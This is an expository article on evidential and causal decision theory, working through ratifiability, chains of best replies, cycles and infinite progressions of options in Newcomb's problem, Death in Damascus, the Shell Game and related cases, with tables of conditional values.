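# Termination of sequences of options under evidential decision theory

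## How supposing a choice can change which option is preferred

Evidential decision theory holds that a rational agent chooses the option she would most like to learn she will choose, because that option is the best evidence of a good outcome. Its main rival, causal decision theory, holds that she chooses the option she expects to bring about the best outcome. The two theories usually agree, but they can disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

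When an agent settles on an option, her choice is evidence, and given that evidence a second option may look better. If she then supposes that she has chosen the second option, a third may look better still, or the first may look better again. Philosophers disagree about whether an evidential decision theorist has any reason to follow such a chain of switches. They also disagree about what a rational agent should do when the chain returns to an earlier option (a cycle) or continues forever without repeating (an indefinite progression, which requires infinitely many options).

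### Evidential and causal expected value

A decision problem consists of options, states and utilities. The options are the acts open to the agent, who can perform exactly one. The states are the ways the world might be in the respects that affect the outcome, and exactly one of them is actual. The utility u(A, s) is a number that measures how much the agent wants the outcome of doing A in state s.

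Both theories rank options by an average of utilities, but they weight the average by different probabilities. The evidential value of an option A is

V(A) = Σ_s P(s | A) u(A, s)

where P(s | A) is the probability of state s given that the agent does A, and the sum runs over all the states. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the standard source for this formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the need for conditional probabilities with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, then studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is also wasted effort, so he had better not study. His mistake is to overlook that studying makes passing more likely. The conditional probabilities correct the mistake, since P(pass | study) is higher than P(pass | not study).

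However, a conditional probability reflects evidence of every kind, whether or not there is any influence behind it. Take a coin whose bias is unknown. Heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second, although the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal theorists therefore hold fixed the probabilities of whatever the agent cannot influence. In its simplest form, the causal expected value of an option is

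U(A) = Σ_s P(s) u(A, s)

where every state s is outside the agent's influence. The restriction on states is essential. The student does influence whether he passes, so a causal theorist cannot use passing and failing as the states in this formula, and would use something like the difficulty of the exam instead. Causal theorists have proposed several more elaborate formulas, but the simple one is enough for the examples below.

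### Two examples

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) retells an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by adding to what the man knows. He now knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance using highly reliable predictions, and that he will die if and only if the book lists the city he is in. He cannot change the entry, but his being in Damascus would be strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, and his being in Aleppo would be strong evidence that it lists Aleppo.

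Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, assigns utilities to a version in which travel slightly lowers utility. Survival is worth 10 units, death is worth 0, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let the book be right 99% of the time whichever city the man chooses. If he supposes that he will stay, he should be 99% confident that Death will come to Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and fleeing is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × (−1) = 8.9, so fleeing looks better. If he supposes that he will flee, he should be 99% confident that Death will come to Aleppo. Fleeing is then worth −0.9 and staying is worth 9.9, so staying looks better.

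The only new information behind these reversals is the man's own leaning. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, describes how they can unfold while he deliberates. At first he thinks the book probably says Damascus, so he prefers Aleppo. He then notices that he is about to go to Aleppo, becomes more confident that the book says Aleppo, and prefers Damascus.

The other example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nozick requires only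 that the agent be almost certain the forecast is correct. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the forecast has a 99% probability of being correct whichever option she takes, and that her utility equals the money she receives.

The evidential values are then

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and evidential theory favours one-boxing by a wide margin. Causal theory favours two-boxing. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. She cannot affect its contents now, so one-boxing has a causal expected value of 1,000,000p and two-boxing has 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever p may be. This is a case of dominance: one option does better than another in every state.

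### The table of conditional values

The reasoning in Damascus used a quantity that is neither the evidential value of an option nor, in general, its causal expected value. The man took his probabilities from the supposition that he would stay, and used them to evaluate fleeing. This is the conditional value of fleeing on the supposition that he stays. In general, for options A and B,

U_A(B) = Σ_s P(s | A) u(B, s)

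where the states are again outside the agent's influence. The subscript names the option that the agent supposes she has chosen, and the brackets hold the option under assessment. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines the same quantity in different notation, as the expected utility an option would have if the agent updated her probabilities for the states on a given proposition. Here that proposition is that she does A.

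Two options give four conditional values, which fit in a table with one column for each supposed choice. The following table shows the values for Newcomb's problem.

| Option under assessment | Supposing that she takes one box | Supposing that she takes two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Two boxes | 991,000 | 11,000 |

If the agent supposes that she will take one box, she is 99% sure that the million is there, and taking both boxes would add the $1,000 in the transparent box. Her expected payoff from taking both is therefore 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. If she supposes instead that she will take both, her expected payoff from taking only one is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, where 0.01 is the chance that the predictor wrongly forecast one-boxing.

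The entries on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, are the evidential values. Skyrms points out that when the supposed choice is also the option being assessed, the formula for U_A(A) is the same as the formula for V(A). Plain evidential theory picks the option with the highest evidential value, so it compares only the two diagonal entries, 990,000 and 11,000. These are calculated with different probabilities that the box contains the million, 99% for the first and 1% for the second.

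A ratifiability test compares entries within a single column, where the probabilities stay the same and only the option varies. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both columns, with 991,000 against 990,000 in the one-box column and 11,000 against 10,000 in the two-box column. The diagonal comparison instead favours one-boxing by $979,000. These results don't contradict each other, because the diagonal measures how good the news of each choice would be, whereas a column measures how the options compare once the agent has taken in the news of one choice. Much of the dispute about chains of switching is over whether the column comparison should matter to someone who accepts evidential theory.

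If the agent has probabilities for her own choices, the causal expected value of an option is the average of its row in the table, with each column weighted by the probability of that column's choice. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two therefore assigns 500,000 to one-boxing and 501,000 to two-boxing. In Newcomb's problem the weights never change the ranking, because two-boxing is ahead in both columns, but in Death in Damascus they do. If the man is 80% confident that he will stay, fleeing has the higher causal expected value, by 6.94 to 2.06. If he is 80% confident that he will flee, staying is ahead by 7.94 to 1.06.

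### Incentives, best replies and ratifiable options

Three definitions can now be read off a table of this kind.

There is an incentive to switch from A to B when U_A(B) is greater than U_A(A), that is, when B's entry in A's column is higher than the diagonal entry. A best reply to A is an option with the highest entry in A's column. An option is ratifiable when it is a best reply to itself, even if other options tie with it.

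A switching chain is a sequence of options in which each option's column gives an incentive to switch to the next. In Newcomb's problem, a chain that begins at one-boxing moves to two-boxing and stops there because two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, the chain never stops because no option is ratifiable.

Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who has predicted which of two acts an agent will perform and has arranged matters so that she gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second if the prediction is right, and nothing if it is wrong. Both acts are ratifiable, although the second pays twice as much. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz imagines an agent who may open one of two boxes, one black and one white, after a nearly perfect predictor has predicted her choice. If the predictor predicted she would open the black box, it contains $2 and the white box contains $1,000,000. If the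 predictor predicted she would open the white box, it contains $1 and the black box contains $1,000.

Supposing a choice can change which option is preferred even when there is no predictor. In Andy Egan's Murder Lesion example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. A brain lesion tends to cause both the decision to shoot and bad aim. Joyce (2009) gives her a 0.75 probability of having the lesion if she shoots and 0.125 if she refrains, and evaluates shooting as though she would miss with the lesion and hit without it. If we suppose that she shoots, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.75 = −5, so refraining looks better. If we suppose that she refrains, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.125 = 7.5 and looks better than refraining.

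The next table lists the conditional values in the five problems, calculated as if the predictions in the Nice Demon and in Schwarz's boxes were certain to be right.

| Problem (A / B) | U_A(A) | U_A(B) | U_B(A) | U_B(B) | Ratifiable | Higher evidential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb (one box / two boxes) | 990,000 | 991,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | Two boxes | One box |
| Death in Damascus (stay / flee) | 0.1 | 8.9 | 9.9 | −0.9 | Neither | Stay |
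| Nice Demon (first act / second act) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Both | Second act |
| Schwarz's boxes (black / white) | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | Neither | Black |
| Murder Lesion (shoot / refrain) | −5 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | Neither | Refrain |

In every row, exactly one option has the highest evidential value, while the number of ratifiable options varies from none to two. The size of an incentive to switch is also largely unrelated to the difference in evidential value. In Schwarz's problem, the black box's evidential value is only $1 higher than the white box's, yet an agent who supposes that she will open the black box has an incentive of $999,998 to switch.

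Following an incentive does not always lead to an option with a higher evidential value, either. Switching from one box to two gains the agent $1,000 according to the figures in the one-box column, but those figures no longer apply once she supposes that she has switched. Two-boxing has an evidential value of 11,000, compared with 990,000 for one-boxing. An evidential theorist can cite this drop as a reason to ignore the incentive. A critic will answer that the switch changes only the agent's information about the money in the box, not the amount.

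### What "B, given that A is chosen" means

An evidential theorist who wants to use the columns has to explain the entries off the diagonal. If "the value of B, given A" meant the ordinary evidential value of B once the agent is certain of doing A, it would require the probability of each state conditional on her doing both A and B. Options exclude one another, so the probability of her doing both is zero. The usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so the value is undefined. Skyrms therefore warns that replacing U with V in the definition of a ratifiable option would produce nonsense.

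The formula for U_A(B) avoids the zero by taking the probabilities of the states from the supposition that the agent does A, and only the utilities from B. But the result then depends on which states the theorist uses, and evidential value does not depend on this in the same way. Suppose someone describes Newcomb's problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". The evidential values are still 990,000 and 11,000, but the conditional values are different. Given one-boxing, the prediction is right with probability 99%, and a two-boxer whose choice was predicted correctly gets $1,000. The value of two-boxing on the supposition of one-boxing therefore falls from 991,000 to 11,000, so one-boxing passes the test it failed before, and by the same method two-boxing now fails it.

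Causal theorists can reject the second description because what the agent does partly determines whether the prediction is right but does not affect the contents of the box. Skyrms acknowledges that picking out the proper states takes causal judgment. Evidential theorists can less comfortably give this reason, since many of them, including Jeffrey, hoped to keep causal notions out of the theory of choice. Jeffrey made sense of the off-diagonal entries by separating choosing an act from performing it, so that an agent could suppose that she had chosen A and still ask about performing B. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, makes the separation explicit by treating a decision as distinct from the act and prior to it. The supposition is then consistent as long as the agent leaves some probability, however small, that she will decide on one act and do another, and the conditional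 values depend on what she thinks such a slip would indicate.

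## When a chain of switching stops, cycles or runs on for ever

Every column in a finite table of conditional values has a highest entry, and the option in that row is a best reply to the choice supposed in that column. We can draw the options as points, with one arrow from each option to a best reply. A chain of best replies follows these arrows. In Newcomb's problem both arrows point to two-boxing, and in Death in Damascus the arrow from each city points to the other.

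An option may have several best replies, so the drawing needs a rule for ties. A ratifiable option's arrow loops back to the option itself, even if other options tie with it. If an option is not ratifiable and several others tie as best replies to it, the agent picks one by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and follows the same rule whenever she returns to that option.

### Why finitely many options lead to a stop or a cycle

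With finitely many options and a fixed rule for ties, every chain of best replies reaches a ratifiable option or enters a cycle. To prove this, let there be n options, and let f(A) be the option at the end of A's arrow. Start at any option A₁, and let A₂ = f(A₁), A₃ = f(A₂) and so on. There are only n options, so at least one must occur twice in the first n + 1 places of this sequence. Let the first repetition be in place j, where the option is the same as in an earlier place i. Each option has only one arrow, so the same options follow place j as follow place i, and the stretch from place i to place j − 1 repeats without end.

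If that stretch contains a single option, the option's arrow is a loop, so the option is ratifiable and the chain stops there. Rabinowicz (1989), in *Stable and Retrievable Options*, calls such an option "stable". If the stretch contains two or more options, they form a cycle and none of them is ratifiable. A chain that stops does so after at most n − 1 switches, and a chain that cycles first repeats an option after at most n switches.

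The proof depends on the fixed rule for ties. Suppose B and C tie as best replies to A, A is the best reply to B, and C is ratifiable. An agent without a fixed rule might go from A to B, back to A, and then to C, where she stops. She would have repeated an option without being stuck in a cycle. Under a fixed rule, her first return to A determines the rest of the chain.

A cycle can have more than two members. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes three boxes, A, B and C, of which the agent may take one. The predictor leaves the predicted box empty, puts $100 in the next box in the order A, B, C, A, and puts a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Whichever box the agent takes, there is an 80% probability that the predictor predicted that box and a 10% probability for each of the others. If she supposes that she will take A, then B is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = 70, while A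 is worth 0 and C is worth −70. The same three values recur, shifted by one box, when she supposes B or C. The arrows therefore run from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. All three boxes have an evidential value of 0.

### How the starting point can decide where a chain ends

The counting proof leaves open which of the two endings a chain will have, and different chains in the same problem can end differently. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, sets out two problems of this kind. The agent is certain that the predictor is accurate, so each column is just the list of payoffs that the predictor arranges after forecasting that choice. One of them is the Nice Demon:

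| Option under assessment | Supposing A | Supposing B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

Each option's arrow loops back to that option, so a chain that starts at A or B stops where it starts. Weirich nevertheless holds that B, which has the higher payoff, is the only rational choice.

*Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper 1986) describes the other problem, Skyrms's Shell Game. An agent may pick one of three shells, A, B or C, and keep what is under it. If the predictor expects her to pick A, there are 10 cents under A and nothing under the others. If the predictor expects B, there is $10 under B and $100 under C. If the predictor expects C, there is $20 under C and $200 under B. The conditional values in dollars are as follows.

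| Option under assessment | Supposing A | Supposing B | Supposing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 20 |

A is its own best reply, so a chain that starts at A stops immediately. The best reply to B is C, and the best reply to C is B, so a chain that starts at either one alternates between them for ever. It never reaches A, even though A is ratifiable.

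The stopping point, A, also has the lowest evidential value of the three options, at 10 cents, compared with $10 for B and $20 for C. Weirich therefore regards C as the rational choice, although only A is ratifiable. Schwarz produces the same pattern by adding an option to his black and white boxes. The agent may now open neither box and receive one cent, and if the predictor foresaw this, both boxes are empty. Opening neither is a stopping point, and the other two options still form a cycle.

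### Best replies and smaller improvements

A switching chain need not move to the best available option at each step. A chain of best replies always takes the largest improvement, but a chain of any improvements may take a smaller one, and the two can end differently. Consider a problem with these conditional values:

| Option under assessment | Supposing X | Supposing Y | Supposing Z |
|---|---|---|---|
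| X | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The best reply to X is Z, where the chain stops. But Y is also an improvement on X, and the only improvement on Y is X. An agent who always takes the smaller gain at X, by switching to Y, will alternate between X and Y for ever.

If we swap the 1 and the 2 in the first column, Y is worth 2 on the supposition of X and Z is worth 1. There are still incentives from X to Y, from X to Z and from Y to X, and only their sizes have changed. But the chain of best replies from X now alternates between X and Y, while the chain that takes the smaller improvement goes to Z and stops. We therefore cannot tell whether a chain of best replies will stop if we know only which incentives exist and not their sizes.

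The two kinds of chain have the same stopping points, because an option is its own best reply exactly when no other option improves on it. With finitely many options, a chain that allows any improvement must also either stop or return to an earlier option. But it can still leave the cycle after returning, because the agent may choose a different improvement the next time she reaches the same option. For example, she may go from X to Y and back several times before she goes to Z.

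Chains of best replies also differ from chains of any improvements in how they treat dominated options. A dominated option is never a best reply, so a chain of best replies can start at one but cannot move to one. A chain of any improvements can do both. Suppose that the man in Damascus can also flee by a toll road, which is otherwise the same as ordinary flight but gives him one unit less utility wherever Death goes. On the supposition that he stays, the toll road is worth 7.9 and staying is worth 0.1. On the supposition that he takes the toll road, staying is worth 9.9 and the toll road −1.9. The toll road and staying therefore form a cycle of improvements, even though ordinary flight dominates the toll road. Weirich's own theory uses even looser chains, which also permit steps between equally good options.

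### A progression that never stops or returns

The counting proof fails when there are infinitely many options, because a chain can always move to one that it has not yet reached. Imagine an endless row of boxes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, of which the agent may take one. She is certain that the predictor has foreseen her choice. The predictor puts something worth 1 in the box that it expects her to take, puts something worth 2 in the next box, and leaves all the others empty. The table begins like this:

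| Box under assessment | Supposing 1 | Supposing 2 | Supposing 3 | Supposing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best reply to box n is always box n + 1, so no box is ratifiable. The numbers in a chain can only rise, so no chain returns to a box it has left. Taking smaller improvements makes no difference, because box n + 1 is the only improvement on box n. The evidential value of every box is 1.

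An infinite set of options does not always produce a progression of this kind. Weirich confines his theory to finite problems but remarks that a problem may have infinitely many options of which only finitely many are interesting. If the man in Damascus could also go to any of infinitely many places where he would certainly die, his best replies would still alternate between Damascus and Aleppo.

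Another kind of infinite problem has no best replies. Suppose box m is worth 1 − 1/m whatever the predictor expects. Each box is then better than the one before it, so no column has a highest entry. There would be no best box even without a predictor. In the row of boxes with payoffs of 1 and 2, every column has a highest entry, and the progression continues only because each supposed choice changes which box is best.

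### Whether a chance device supplies a stopping point

In finite problems, an agent can often obtain a ratifiable option by letting a chance device choose the act. Harper assumes that Death can predict which mixed option a person adopts but not what the device will select. If the man adopts an even mixture of Damascus and Aleppo, he should think Death equally likely to go to either city. When the cities are otherwise equally attractive, neither is better than the mixture, so he has no incentive to switch.

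The Shell Game has a similar stopping point. Suppose that the agent picks B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, and that the predictor's forecasts then have the same probabilities. B and C are each worth about 73.33 (2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 200 for B, and 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 20 for C), and A is worth nothing. Weirich reports a different mixture, with probability 1/2 for each of B and C, because he treats the predictor as a player whose only aim is to be right. If the agent mixes evenly, forecasts of B and C are equally likely to be right, so the predictor can forecast B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, which makes the agent indifferent between them.

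No such mixture exists for the row of numbered boxes, on the assumption that the predictor foresees the mixture but not what the device will select. Let p(m) be the probability with which the device selects box m. On the supposition that the agent adopts this mixture, p(m) is also the probability that the predictor forecast m. Box m contains 2 if the forecast was m − 1 and 1 if it was m, so its conditional value is

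U_p(m) = 2p(m − 1) + p(m)

where p(0) = 0. The value of the mixture is the average of these values, each weighted by p(m). An average is as high as the highest value only when every item with a positive weight has that highest value. A ratifiable mixture would therefore have to consist entirely of boxes that tie for best.

Let k be the lowest-numbered box that the device might select. Box k has value p(k), because the device never selects box k − 1. Box k + 1 has value 2p(k) + p(k + 1), which is at least twice the value of box k. Box k is therefore not among the best boxes, so the agent has an incentive to abandon the mixture. Every mixture of boxes numbered from 1 upwards has a lowest-numbered box, so no such mixture is ratifiable.

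If the row were endless in both directions, with boxes numbered −1, −2 and so on as well, a mixture of finitely many boxes would still have a lowest member, so the earlier argument would rule it out. A mixture of infinitely many boxes might have no lowest member, but it could not be ratifiable either. The values of all the boxes add up to 3, because the probabilities sum to 1 and each is counted twice in the total, once doubled and once unchanged. In a ratifiable mixture, all the boxes included would need the same positive value, and infinitely many of them would add up to more than 3.

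Some mixtures are almost ratifiable. If the device selects among the first 100 boxes with equal probability, box 1 is worth 0.01, each of boxes 2 to 100 is worth 0.03, and the mixture is worth 0.0298. The agent's incentive to leave the mixture is only 0.0002. Including more boxes reduces this incentive further, but it also reduces what she can expect to receive. The mixture is already worth less than 0.03, whereas she is certain of getting 1 if she takes any one box.

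All this depends on what the predictor can foresee. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz considers a version of Death in Damascus in which Death can foresee how a state of indecision will end. If death is worth −10 and survival 0, being evenly undecided is worth −10, because Death will be waiting wherever the man goes. Supposing he is evenly undecided, deciding outright on either city would be worth −5, so the indecision is unstable. An even mixture is also unstable if Death can foresee what the randomising device will select.

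In the numbered boxes, such foresight has the opposite effect. If the predictor can foresee what the device will select, the agent is certain to receive 1 from any mixture. On the supposition that she adopts an even mixture of the first 100 boxes, no single box is worth more than 0.03, so this mixture is ratifiable. But if the predictor instead leaves the predicted box empty and still puts 2 in the next one, no mixture is ratifiable, with or without foresight. With foresight, every mixture is worth 0, while the box after any that the device might select is worth more than 0. Without foresight, the lowest box in the mixture is worth 0 and the one after it is worth more.

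### Suppositions and changes of mind

A chain of suppositions does not take place in time. An agent who supposes that she will take box 1, and then that she will take box 2, is replacing the first supposition with the second, not imagining that she takes one box after the other. She could fill in the columns of the table in any order. A progression runs on for ever only in the sense that, like the whole numbers, it has no last member. She can see from the general rule that no numbered box is ratifiable, without considering the boxes one at a time. Weirich keeps timing out of his theory by assuming that thought is instantaneous, so that an agent decides on the evidence she has at the moment of decision. If thought takes time, he adds, it may be appropriate for her decision to fit the evidence she had slightly earlier.

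People usually pass through states of partial confidence when they change their minds, and no single column of the table represents these states. Harper imagines someone who first gives staying in Damascus a probability of 0.6 and then begins to incline towards Aleppo. In Skyrms's models of gradual deliberation, this person ends up giving each city a probability of 1/2, even though the chain of best replies in the same problem alternates forever. Someone who deliberates gradually therefore may not follow a cycle that appears in the table.

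The starting point also has a different effect when the agent is only partly confident of what she will choose. In the Nice Demon, if p is the agent's probability that she will choose A, the causal expected value of A is p and that of B is 2(1 − p), so A has the higher value only when p is greater than 2/3. In the Shell Game, Harper calculates that some other shell has a higher causal expected value than A unless the agent is more than 99.86% sure that the predictor expected A. An agent who starts by giving the three shells equal probability will therefore rate another shell above A, even though a chain that starts from the supposition of A stops there at once.

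The arrows can change while an agent deliberates, because they depend on the probability of each state given each choice. Skyrms points out that an act may be ratifiable when deliberation begins and stop being ratifiable before it ends. In the Nice Demon, for instance, the agent might come to believe that the demon does no better than a coin toss. If the agent then supposes that she chooses A, B is worth 1 and A only 0.5, so A is no longer ratifiable. Gallow excludes such shifts from his three-box problem by stipulating that the predictor's reliability does not depend on how the agent deliberates.

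A real switch can also cost money. In one of Gallow's variations, the agent tells an assistant to take box A, and the assistant offers to take B instead for $60, with C no longer available. The predictions now concern the box the assistant finally takes. Whichever of the two boxes the agent supposes that to be, paying for B has an expected value $10 higher than keeping A. A causal theorist will therefore pay, although she could have named B at the start for free. When the agent only supposes one choice after another, moving from A to B is free and C remains available.

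## The view that evidential value alone settles the choice

An evidential theorist can decline to follow a switching chain at all. On the plainest version of her view, she works out V for each option, takes one with the highest V, and ignores whether another would look better on the supposition that she had chosen it. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, recommends that agents think about what their decisions reveal instead of what they cause. An incentive to switch confuses what two different decisions reveal. When the man in Damascus supposes that he will stay and values fleeing at 8.9, he combines the act of fleeing with evidence that he has only if he stays, so an evidential theorist sees no reason to act on that figure.

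Her view is also simpler than its rivals, because V, unlike the conditional values, does not require her to sort states into those she can influence and those she cannot. Schwarz, who defends causal theory, grants that evidential theory is conceptually simpler and counts this in its favour.

### Why growing confidence in an option does not change its value

Suppose the man is 80% confident that he will stay. His probability for staying and meeting Death in Damascus is 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, and dividing by 0.8 gives a probability of 0.99 that Death comes to Damascus given that he stays. If his confidence in staying drops to 20%, the joint probability drops to 0.198, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.99 again. V(stay) is therefore 0.1 and V(flee) is −0.9 in both cases, although the same change of confidence reverses the order of the causal expected values.

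The general proof is short. Let the agent's probabilities change from P to P′ only because she changes her probabilities for her options A₁, A₂ and so on. Jeffrey's rule for such a change is

P′(X) = Σ_i P(X | A_i) P′(A_i)

for any proposition X. Let X be the proposition that she does A_k and that state s is actual. Options exclude one another, so every term of the sum is zero except the one for A_k, and P′(A_k and s) = P(s | A_k) P′(A_k). Dividing both sides by P′(A_k) gives P′(s | A_k) = P(s | A_k). The utilities have not changed either, so V(A_k) is the same as before. Causal expected value uses the unconditional probability P(s), which the rule does change.

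In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow calls a decision theory stable if it can rank the options from two tables alone, one giving the utility of each option in each state and the other giving the probability of each state given each option. Evidential decision theory is stable. But Gallow proves, from modest assumptions, that every stable theory violates a causal version of Savage's Sure Thing Principle. According to this principle, if an agent cannot influence whether a proposition E is true, and two options are equally rational on the supposition that E is false, she may compare them by supposing that E is true.

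A small change to Newcomb's problem shows how an evidential theorist violates the principle. In this version, the second box contains its $1,000 only when the opaque box contains the million, and the agent can see into neither. If the million is absent, both options pay nothing. If it is present, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the principle favours two-boxing. Yet with a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxing has an evidential value of 990,000 and two-boxing has 10,010. Someone who takes one box in the original problem will probably not mind this result, since the disagreement is the same in both problems. Gallow's proof also applies to stable versions of causal theory, whose supporters may find the violation harder to accept.

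### When the conditional probabilities do change

The proof assumes that deliberation gives the agent no evidence except about which option she will choose. More generally, V stays fixed during deliberation if

P(s | A and D) = P(s | A)

for every option A, every state s and every fact D that she might learn by deliberating. Her act then screens off the course of her deliberation from the state: given the act, the way she reached it is no further evidence. She must also give every option some positive probability, because V is undefined for an option that she is certain not to take.

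Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) makes a similar condition part of Newcomb's problem. A participant's probability that the forecast is correct, given her choice, must stay the same whatever else she knows. This includes facts about her own thinking, such as that she first leaned towards one box or has just recalled Nozick's arguments for taking two.

The condition can fail if the agent notices she is wavering and believes that the predictor does badly with people who waver. If R is the predictor's reliability, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000R and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, so one-boxing is worth more only when R is above 0.5005. If she now thinks the predictor is no better than a coin toss, two-boxing is worth 501,000 and one-boxing 500,000, so an evidential theorist will switch to two-boxing. Neal raises a doubt of this kind about participants who remain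 very uncertain until they choose, but he expects such wavering to be rare in the standard problem. On some accounts of deliberation, P(s | A) changes routinely, but becoming more confident in an act does not by itself change it.

### Verdicts in the earlier examples

When the two cities are equally attractive and the appointment book is equally reliable about both, staying and fleeing have the same expected value, and the man may do either. In Khan's version, fleeing lowers his payoff by one unit, so he should stay. A difference in reliability could reverse this verdict. If the book is right with probability r when he flees, fleeing is worth 9 − 10r, which is more than the 0.1 he expects from staying only when r is below 0.89.

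In the Shell Game, an evidential theorist picks C, which has the highest evidential value. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use a version in which the three shells pay $1, $9 and $9 when the predictor expects them to be picked. An evidential theorist may pick either of the $9 shells, even though the other one probably contains $10.

In the endless row of boxes, the predictor puts 1 in the box it expects her to take and 2 in the next. Every box therefore has an evidential value of 1, so she may take any of them. If she decides on box 7, she can predict that box 8 contains 2. But deciding on box 8 would be evidence that it contains 1, so she gains no evidential value by changing her mind.

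This result depends on the tie. Suppose the predictor instead puts 1 − 1/n in box n when it expects her to take box n, and still puts 2 in the next box. The evidential values are then 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. They get closer to 1 without reaching it, so evidential theory also produces an endless sequence, in which every box is worse than the next one and none has the highest V.

The best reply to each box is still the next one, but the agent gets this sequence only by supposing one choice after another. Her evidential ranking does not depend on that process, because she can calculate the evidential value V of every box before she leans towards any of them, and these values stay the same as her confidence about which box she will choose changes.

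Choosing a box with a chance device does not help. If the predictor can foresee which box the device will select, the value of a mixture is an average of numbers below 1. If it can foresee only the mixture, the value is the sum over all boxes m of 2p(m)p(m − 1) + (1 − 1/m)p(m)², where p(m) is the probability of selecting box m. This is less than the square of the sum of all the p(m), which is 1. So for any mixture, some single box is better.

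A rule that permits only the option with the highest V would forbid every box. An evidential theorist could weaken the rule to permit any option whose V is close enough to the limit of 1. Box 1,000, for instance, is only 0.001 short. But nothing in the theory determines how close is close enough. Causal theorists face the same difficulty whenever they have an endless list of ever better options, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer either theory.

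### Newcomb insurance

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed describes a two-stage problem he calls Newcomb insurance. In the first stage, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. In the second stage, after choosing but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives the total payoffs in dollars and the evidential values for a predictor that is 80% reliable.

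| Strategy | One-boxing forecast | Two-boxing forecast | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | 125 | −75 | 85 |
| One box, bet wrong | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet right | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet wrong | 175 | −25 | 15 |

An evidential theorist takes one box and bets that the forecast was right, whether she settles on a whole strategy in advance or chooses one stage at a time. After she has taken one box, betting that the forecast was right is worth $5 to her on average, and betting that it was wrong is worth −$5.

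Ahmed uses the case to answer the complaint that a one-boxer in the original problem knows she would have done better by taking both boxes. The complaint relies on a rule against choosing any option that the agent knows to be worse for her than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this rule for single choices should also accept it for sequences of choices, and that causal theorists break it for sequences.

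A causal theorist who chooses one stage at a time will bet that the forecast was right, because she thinks this 80% likely. If she foresees the bet, she will take one box when she thinks a one-boxing forecast more likely than not, and two boxes when she thinks it less likely. In either case, reversing both her choice of boxes and her bet would have paid $50 more, whatever the forecast was.

The evidential theorist's strategy is also dominated. Ahmed accepts this but argues that "you could have done better" applies to both theories, so it cannot be a reason to prefer causal theory. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) attributes the causal theorist's difficulty to how she handles the evidence her own acts provide. She ignores what a choice indicates while making it, but has to take this into account in later decisions.

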